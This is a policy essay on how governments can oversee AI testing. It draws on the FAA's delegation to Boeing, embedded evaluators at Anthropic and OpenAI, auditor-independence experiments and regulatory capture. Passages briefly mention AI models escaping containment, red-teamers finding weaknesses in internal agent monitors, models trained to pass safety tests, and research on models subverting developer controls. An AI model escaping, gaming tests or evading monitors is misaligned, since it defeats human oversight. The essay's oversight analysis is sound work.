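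On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times on false data from one sensor. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review argues that the FAA would probably have caught the flaw if it had kept the work. In its view, fully informed FAA specialists would probably have demanded an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls. This is plausible but uncertain. When Boeing put lithium batteries in its 787, the FAA recognized the danger and set nine special conditions for them, but it still missed a gap in Boeing's safety assessment. In January 2013, batteries on two of the aircraft caught fire or gave off smoke.

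These problems arose even though nearly everyone followed the rules. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no "noncompliances". *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 report by the DOT Office of Inspector General, concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process and that it led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. In a statement published by AJOT, the House committee's senior Republicans likewise said that the agency had followed its process but that the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look.

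### How a regulator loses its skill

Engineers learn to judge safety analyses by working through many of them. If the regulator delegates most of that work, its younger staff get less practice before its experienced staff retire. The regulator is then inclined to delegate the next difficult document too, because only the manufacturer's staff understand it.

Some of this seems to have happened at the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some of the engineers overseeing Boeing were new and had limited certification experience. It warned that those working on the MAX may have lacked the technical insight to assess it "due to lack of involvement". In 2015, the inspector general found that the FAA had no thorough way to decide how many people it needed to oversee delegation. FAA inspectors often reported minor matters such as paperwork errors, which they could find without understanding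 the aircraft.

FAA staff noticed the decline too. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 54% of respondents in the aircraft certification branch thought the agency did not delegate appropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the safety staff who received the survey answered it, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply. Nobody seems to have measured the engineers' skill before and after 2005, so the evidence for a decline is testimony and a plausible mechanism. More training would not have helped in some disputes, where FAA specialists spotted a danger but their own managers overruled them in Boeing's favour.

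Stein and colleagues advise government AI institutes to build expertise by carrying out audits themselves. The FAA's experience supports this advice, since an agency that only reads other people's audits may gradually lose the ability to judge their quality.

### What it would cost to end delegation

Two weeks after the second crash, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to bring all the delegated work in house. The Associated Press' *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019) reports his estimate, and AINonline's *Lawmakers Critical of ODA, Question Training in Max Hearing* (2019) gives the same figures.

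The estimate covers every manufacturer, not only Boeing, and works out at $180,000 per employee. The FAA's whole aviation safety organization had 7,147 people at the time of the staff survey, so it would have had to more than double. Many of the recruits would presumably have come from the manufacturers, leaving them short of engineers. Elwell was defending delegation when he gave the estimate, and neither news report explains how the agency reached it, so it is best to treat it as a rough guide.

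Even if the estimate is right, it is an argument only against ending delegation altogether. Better oversight would cost far less. The office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers. At $180,000 per engineer, doubling that number would have cost $4.3 million a year, and increasing it tenfold would have cost about $39 million a year. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion.

Elwell also argued that delegation had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs for decades". US airlines had one passenger death on about 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. Reckless delegation would probably have caused more disasters.

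But the safety record doesn't isolate the effect of delegation. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also prevent accidents, and many aircraft in service were certified before 2005. American figures also leave out foreign airlines, which operated both of the MAX flights that crashed, killing 346 people. An agency that judged its certification work by deaths on American carriers could have seen no problem even after those crashes. The House committee thinks the good record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

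### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to fix the parts of the process that had failed in certifying the 737 MAX.

| What happened with MCAS | What the 2020 law requires |
|---|---|
| Boeing described the software as an addition to an older system | Manufacturers must disclose how a system works and fails if it can change the flight path without a pilot's command |
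| Certification relied on an untested assumption about how fast pilots would react | The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings that depend on them |
| Boeing chose its own authorized representatives | The FAA must approve new representatives |
| Concerns stayed inside Boeing | Neither the company nor the FAA may stop representatives from talking to FAA staff, and the law penalizes managers who interfere with their work |

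The law also set up an expert panel to review manufacturers' delegated units. Separately, the FAA began using technical advisory boards, which take a second look at a design. It formed one to recertify the MAX and another for Boeing's 777X, according to a library guide from Union College.

These reforms address real failures, but a rule about independence is hard to enforce inside a company. Even when the FAA retested the MAX after the crashes, Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The earlier assumption about pilots' reaction times had already proved wrong, and those involved knew how much depended on it.

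Two months after the law passed, the DOT Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The auditors thought it was still unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious risk at Boeing. They wrote that "much work remains", as quoted in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

The expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its delegated unit in ways that made retaliation against representatives less likely. The law had changed who approved the representatives, but they remained Boeing employees, and managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first.

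A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the plane had left Boeing's factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The accident bears on the FAA's ability to supervise Boeing, but it was a manufacturing failure, so it doesn't show that the new certification rules had failed. In October 2024 the inspector general found the FAA's processes for overseeing Boeing's production ineffective, and in June 2025 federal investigators named weak FAA oversight as a contributing factor in the accident.

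The agency did take back some of the work. It stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, and issued them itself. In March 2025 it was still promising heightened oversight of the company (Baratti, 2025, *FAA To Recruit 2,000 Air Traffic Controllers*). That September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates, with the company and the FAA alternating weeks. This is a sensible way to restore delegation because FAA inspectors stay in practice and can compare Boeing's results with their own.

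### What carries over to AI

Of the problems in the Boeing case, the knowledge gap between company and regulator applies most directly to AI testing. Boeing's engineers understood MCAS better than the FAA did, and an AI company's engineers know far more about their model than a visiting tester can learn in a week. The MAX also shows that a company's knowledge is of limited use to a regulator if staff don't pass it on. An AI company's testers may well be the first to notice a dangerous behaviour, so a government that relies on them needs to let them report it directly, without asking their manager.

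Schedule pressure also affects both industries. Managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money. The emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing show similar pressure. Late changes are probably a greater danger in AI than in aviation, because a company can alter a model in an afternoon. An evaluation of last week's version could mislead a government much as Boeing's outdated plans misled the FAA.

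The FAA had decades of expertise to lose, while government AI testers are still building theirs. If a government delegated most AI testing to companies now, its staff might never learn enough to supervise them.

Delegation is safer in aviation partly because the standards are settled. An FAA engineer and a Boeing engineer can usually agree on what a part must do before either tests it. AI has no comparable agreement on how much help with hacking is too much, so a government that delegates the test may end up delegating the standard too.

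Failure rates are also much easier to measure in aviation than in AI. Airlines make millions of similar flights a year, and investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed. An AI model may be in use for only a few months before it is replaced, and any harm it helps cause may never be traced to it. An AI regulator would therefore have trouble telling whether its delegates were doing a good job or had been lucky.

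The FAA can also stop a dangerous aircraft from flying. It was slow to ground the MAX, acting three days after the second crash and later than China, the European Union and Canada, but it then kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. The European Commission has a similar power over AI models. No general US law gives American officials that power, and they used an export-control order to interrupt Anthropic's models in June 2026.

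In-house testing would cost less for AI than for aviation, because only a few companies build frontier models. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of employees to audit them. That is far more than the American testing centre can afford on its present budget, but far fewer than the 10,000 estimated for aviation.

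## Outside evaluators paid by firms or licensed by governments

The engineers who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA were Boeing employees. An outside evaluator doesn't work for the company it evaluates, and a government that relies on one doesn't have to hire the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues think the job might need. But people call very different arrangements "independent". If a company picks the evaluator, pays it, decides what it sees and can dismiss it after a bad report, the evaluator may have little more freedom than a Boeing engineer. So for each arrangement we need to know who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, what it may see, what it may publish and who can dismiss it.

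Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, which was too late to catch an escape like the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many dangers depend on the company's monitors and working habits as much as on the model. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the company for weeks or months as embedded assessors, with access to its internal systems.

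### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. The six have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, the same kind of gap that the FAA never closed with Boeing.

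METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Anthropic's terms as quoted in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

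Anthropic doesn't pay for any of this. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* rules out compensation for its risk assessments. METR is funded by donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. That is seven times the American testing centre's annual budget, although donors may spread the money over several years.

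METR can still lose its access by publishing an unwelcome report. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many friends in the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to give up the audit.

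The point about revoking access seems the strongest. Anthropic likens the six to the resident examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for the regulator, and the bank can't remove them. Dismissing METR after such a public commitment would embarrass Anthropic, which offers some protection while people are paying attention.

From August to October 2026, METR used internal figures and interviews with researchers to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's public report had said that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated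 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Nobody could have learned this from the public report. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR noted that readers were left relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This reason is convenient for Anthropic but also serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk under review.

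The terms of that review let Anthropic redact anything non-public. The redaction categories agreed for the six embedded staff were narrower, so later reports may contain more evidence.

Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls publishing a conclusion without the facts behind it "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. A company may show an auditor things it would never show the public, and the public at least gets the auditor's verdict. But readers can't tell a careful verdict from one that is friendly to the company.

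Evaluators may also have to give up comparing companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Buck says the report was deliberately made very hard to use for comparing the four. He sees a trade-off between access and comparison, because a company that might come last in a public ranking has less reason to share its secrets. A government tester such as UK AISI can compare companies more freely, but it has rarely seen as much of their internal workings.

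### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited assignment. Apollo Research is placing six people inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens while staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

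Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise used only by OpenAI employees, and can read a large number of transcripts. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee but provides computing, equipment and desks.

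Transluce controls what its report says, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish anything about models that remain internal. The escape that made OpenAI pause its training in September involved a research model, and if Transluce found the same tendency in an internal model, it couldn't tell the public. The complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. The committee has authority over the company, but it is the company's own overseer and not a public body.

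Apollo has a different restriction. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a leaky test environment, but has no documents to show for it. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule makes some sense, because a casual remark may be wrong. But the Boeing engineers' doubts about MCAS also began as questions among colleagues, and an embedded assessor is best placed to hear that kind of evidence.

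Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but its role is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's.

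None of the four has reported yet. In an earlier exercise, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found a number of new weaknesses, according to METR. A single METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March, also in three weeks. Both companies had their own staff working on those monitors, so a small outside team with good access can evidently find faults in a few weeks that insiders have missed.

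OpenAI describes its agreements as part of keeping its promises under the White House accord. The accord doesn't specify who pays the auditor or what the auditor sees and publishes. METR's broad access at Anthropic and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI could both count as compliance. A company that wanted less scrutiny could probably also comply by hiring a firm to go through a checklist.

### What Gujarat learned about paying auditors

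The best evidence on how auditors' honesty is affected by who chooses and pays them comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to have an annual environmental audit. The regulator approved the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment with the regulator.

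The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the rest as they were. Under the new system:

1. The plant no longer picked its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, whatever the report said.
3. Independent technical staff returned to the plants and repeated about a fifth of the readings, without warning the auditor which ones.
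4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was actually above it. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill in measuring dust did not explain the false reports. Pollution from plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest change relative to the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest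 report, because the regulator could shut them down.

A little algebra explains why such a package could work. An auditor who cares only about money does better by telling the truth if

r × P > q × V

where r is the chance that a recheck exposes a false report, P is the penalty for one, q is the added chance of losing the client after an honest bad report, and V is the value of that client's future business. Suppose a client pays an auditor $2 million a year and would normally stay for five more years, so V is $10 million. An honest bad report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, which costs $3 million on average. If rechecks expose one false report in five, the penalty has to exceed $15 million before honesty pays. Random assignment reduces q to almost nothing, because the client can't fire the auditor, and then even a small penalty is enough. (These figures are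 invented.)

The experiment introduced random assignment, the pooled fee and the rechecks together, so it can't cleanly separate their effects. It suggests that a government licence is weak protection by itself, since the auditors in the corrupt system already had the regulator's approval.

The Gujarat system would be harder to apply to AI than to factory pollution. A second technician can measure the same chimney and get a comparable number, but two teams testing the same model for deception may use different methods and disagree in good faith. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors to draw from, whereas AI has only a handful of capable evaluators, each with its own speciality. A random draw might send a biology group to examine a company's network security. Drawing only from evaluators qualified for each type of audit would avoid that, but for some types there may be only two or three.

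Rotation would also lose expertise, because an evaluator that has spent six months learning a company's systems takes that knowledge with it when it is replaced. A government could instead choose the evaluator for a fixed term of several years, during which the company couldn't dismiss it. This would keep most of the benefit of random assignment, as long as the company had no say in renewal.

### Licensed auditors in the two House bills

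In June 2026 Obernolte, the sponsor of the testing centre's bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require outside audits of "large frontier developers", meaning companies that build frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditors would be independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the testing centre.

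According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a developer would have to retain a licensed organisation within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that. The auditors would check whether the developer was complying with the law, including its duty to publish a safety framework, and judge whether its measures against catastrophic risk were adequate. Checking compliance is fairly routine, but judging adequacy goes well beyond the White House accord, whose auditors only assess whether a company's controls work.

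Developers would have to give the auditors unredacted documents and any other information they reasonably needed, but could impose reasonable security rules. Each report would describe what the auditors examined, their methods, the limits of their work and any weakness they found. If a model later showed an unexpected ability, the auditors might have to supplement their report. The centre's director could order extra audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model, or to check an earlier finding.

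The reports would go to the testing centre. A developer that avoided the audit or misled the auditors could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. A year of fines would total at most $365 million, which is 73% of revenue for a company just above the threshold but less than 1% for one with $50 billion in revenue, so the biggest developers could treat the fines as a cost of doing business. State attorneys general could also ask a court to order a company to comply, which might worry those developers more.

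Obernolte and Trahan later turned part of the draft into a separate bill. According to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports. The audit requirement probably has a better chance of passing separately, because the most contested clause in the 269-page draft was unrelated to auditing. That clause would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

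| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Licensed auditor in the June draft | Gujarat's new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | The developer, from licensed organisations | A random draw |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Transluce, with computing and desks from OpenAI | Presumably the developer | A common pool |
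| What it may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Unredacted material that the audit reasonably needs | The plant's emissions |
| Where the findings go | To the public, except for narrow categories | To the public, except for internal models and non-public information | To the testing centre | To the regulator |
| Who can dismiss it | Anthropic | OpenAI | Presumably the developer, while the centre controls the licence | Not the plant |

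The draft would give auditors a legal right to information, which neither METR nor Transluce has. It would also let the centre order a second audit to check the first. But each developer would still hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. A developer unhappy with a strict report could try another licensed organisation six months later. Congress could fix this cheaply by having the centre assign auditors and collect their fees from developers.

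The voluntary arrangements allow more public scrutiny than the draft would. METR publishes its reports, so outside researchers can at least challenge its reasoning. A confidential report to the centre can contain more evidence, but few people will know if the centre ignores it.

### Objections from industry and evaluators

The technology trade group NetChoice broadly supports the draft but objects to what its policy director, Patrick Hedger, calls an "aggressive auditing regime". He fears that mandatory data sharing could expose trade secrets and private records. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, replies that going without such auditors would be riskier, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

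Hedger's concern about security is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with deep access to several developers would be an attractive target for spies, perhaps more so than any one of the companies. But companies can reduce this danger by having auditors work on company premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. The draft would permit this too, because it allows reasonable security rules. The concern therefore supports controlling where auditors work more than it supports keeping them out.

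In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Accountants can check a balance sheet because companies make standard claims under settled rules, but AI developers don't make standard claims about safety, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour only because its training taught it to pass. Cotra would rather have companies publish more evidence, so that researchers can argue about it and work out what the standards should be.

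This is a good reason to be wary of a licensed auditor's verdict that a company's safeguards are "adequate". The certificate would look like a financial audit but rest on much weaker science. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer, in which the developer would state specific safety claims and the evaluators would try to prove them false. A visiting evaluator can test the claim "Our monitors would catch an agent that copied itself to another server" in an afternoon, but not the claim "Our model doesn't want to escape".

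Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, adds that evaluators use inconsistent methods, so readers can't easily compare their results. They may also test a model without the scaffold that turns it into an agent. A licensing body would have to resolve these problems before it could judge the quality of an audit.

Evaluators must also decide what to do when a company refuses them information. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies on safety, gave Google a poor rating on security partly because Google had disclosed little. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible, presumably because they knew more about its security than the raters did. But an evaluator who gives companies the benefit of the doubt rewards them for hiding their weaknesses. A legal right to information, like the one in the draft, would mostly solve this problem.

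### How much staff the government would still need

Under the draft, the testing centre would decide which organisations deserve a licence and settle disputes, so it would need staff who can recognise a bad evaluation. Anthropic, for example, described the speed-up in its models' improvement since October 2025 as less than two, and METR calculated it as 1.97. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. An official without technical training might regard the difference between Anthropic's figure and METR's as trivial, and would need to know a fair amount of statistics to say which assumption was reasonable.

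Rechecking would take the most people. Suppose that the law covers six developers, each with two audits a year, and that a full audit takes as much work as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, six people for four months. The outside organisations would need

6 developers × 2 audits × 6 people × 4 months = 288 months of work a year

or 24 full-time people. If the government repeated a fifth of their work, as in Gujarat, it would need about five. That is a real saving compared with doing everything in-house.

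But Apollo's pilot covers only one kind of danger. If hacking, biology and the security of the company's own systems each needed a team of the same size, the outside organisations would employ 96 people and the government would need 19 to recheck their work. At the $454,000 per person implied by the Institute for Progress's model, those 19 would cost $8.6 million a year. The American centre can now afford about 22 people, so it would have about three left for licensing, disputes and its own tests.

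The draft's sponsors seem to have anticipated this. Their draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus the licence fees it collects, and would let it pay key technical experts more than usual. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. J.B. Branch, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that the law would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

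The draft would also end the centre's authority three years after becoming law. By then, a developer first audited at the one-year deadline would have had about five audits. The centre would find it hard to recruit good people to supervise the auditors because its authority might end so soon.

Money also can't quickly produce more experts. METR lists about 25 technical staff besides its leaders, so sending six people to Anthropic is a large commitment, and METR has also promised OpenAI two assessments. Apollo has another six people at OpenAI. If Congress required two audits a year of every large developer, evaluators would have to grow fast, and they would compete with the testing centre, UK AISI and the AI companies for the same engineers. The centre would probably be outbid for many of them, because donors and clients aren't bound by federal pay scales.

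Governments already rely on the same few organisations. UK AISI helps fund METR, and the EU AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI. This is a sensible way to get expertise that a government can't hire. But an office that learned its methods from METR would have trouble telling when those methods were wrong, so it would need some experts trained elsewhere to recheck METR's work.

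## How industry and politicians can bend testing

Even a skilled, well-funded testing body can slant its findings to please AI companies or politicians. The companies have influence because the body needs their models, information and often their former employees. Politicians have influence because they choose its director and set its budget. The two groups sometimes want opposite things. In June 2026, for example, the American government's export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models, which the company would not have asked for.

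### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. A rule may be worth millions to each of a few companies while costing each member of the public a few cents, so the companies have far more reason to follow its details and lobby. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where many farmers owned trucks and lower where trucks competed most directly with the railways.

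Stigler's theory makes almost any rule that a company likes look suspicious. OpenAI has asked policymakers to strengthen the American testing centre. It may have done so because the paperwork would burden smaller rivals or because it worries about accidents, and we can't tell which from the request alone.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture has to do three things:

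1. Say what the public interest requires, clearly enough for others to dispute it.
2. Show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still helps but less than it should. For AI testing, strong capture might mean a worthless official certificate that is so widely trusted that customers stop checking for themselves.

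This test is hard to meet. The June 2026 executive order, for example, allowed no more than 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an early outline. Developers gain from the shorter period, but to establish capture, a critic would have to argue that 90 days was better for the public, and show that developers pushed for the cut and that officials made it for that reason.

Some influence leaves no evidence of this kind. In a chapter of the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak describes cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. This can happen without anyone asking for a favour. In 2010 another legal scholar, Wendy Wagner, described information capture, in which companies can gain control of a decision by sending an agency so much technical material that nobody else can follow the argument.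 AI testers are more likely to get too little information than too much, but the effect is similar if they see a danger only as the company describes it, as the FAA did with Boeing's flight-control software.

A company that tests its own models already acts in its own interest, so the people open to capture are the officials, auditors and board members who check its work.

### Jobs before and after government

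Many government testers once worked for AI companies, and many could work for one again. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Companies also recruit people with political connections. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, has joined Anthropic's board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*.

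Researchers have found that some officials who hope for a job at a company go easy on it, while others are tough on it, perhaps to show that they are worth hiring.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners were more lenient toward law firms that later hired them. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications. They make many similar decisions, and the patent office mostly assigns applications within a technical field without regard to who filed them. Tabakovic and Wollmann could therefore compare how an examiner treated a future employer with how the same examiner treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that employer.

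Examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests the extra patents were of lower quality. This evidence nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test, although it doesn't show that the firms asked for anything.

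Ed deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively than their colleagues. The exception was the commission's Washington office, where there were some signs of leniency.

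The difference is probably due to who sees the work. A trial lawyer wins or loses in public, so a tough record impresses any potential employer. When an examiner grants a patent that should have been refused, hardly anyone notices except the applicant who benefits. AI testers do both kinds of work. A tester who publishes a clever way round a company's safeguards gains a reputation that may lead that company to hire them. One who privately advises that a model is safe enough to release is more like the patent examiner. The prospect of a job in industry is therefore a bigger danger when a testing body keeps its findings secret.

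The movement of staff between AI companies and government, which critics object to, is also how governments get good testers. Most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at companies that build them. A government that refused to hire them would depend more on what companies told it, which is also a form of capture. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute still reported that it could get past the safeguards of every system it tested. A shared background isn't by itself evidence of capture, because it doesn't show that policy changed or that a company did anything to change it.

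Hiring testers from AI companies can create blind spots. A team recruited entirely from three AI companies might regard a five-day test as normal because that's how their old employers worked. Some colleagues from intelligence, chemical safety or bank supervision would probably find it strange.

The prospect of an industry job sways government testers more than other civil servants because AI companies pay so much more. It still gives a company less influence over them than it has over its own testers, whom it can promote or dismiss.

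### What drug companies' fees did to drug review

Fees from AI companies could fund a larger testing body. The most studied example of companies paying their regulator is American drug regulation. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing new medicines. In return, the agency accepted deadlines, aiming to decide most standard applications within 12 months (later ten) and the most important ones within six.

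The FDA soon came to depend on the fees. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (2020), found that average annual fees rose from $66 million in the programme's first five years to $820 million in 2013–2017. By 2018 the fees paid about 80% of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs. Review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017.

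Drug companies gain influence over the FDA when the fees they pay it come up for renewal. Congress has to reauthorise the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies that pay. The fee doesn't buy an approval, because a company pays it whether or not the FDA approves its drug.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the difference wasn't statistically significant in the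 agency's own data. A larger analysis by Carpenter and colleagues in 2012 again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

Faster review also saved lives. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs under the fee programme had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of no more than about 56,000 years. If those figures are roughly right, the programme did patients more good than harm, despite the risk near the deadlines.

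The fees and the deadlines were introduced together, so the research can't fully separate their effects. The bunching suggests that the deadlines caused most of the harm. This is a concern for AI testing, which already has much tighter deadlines and no fees. How far the benefits would apply to AI depends on how much the public loses when a model is delayed by a month, which nobody seems to have estimated with comparable care.

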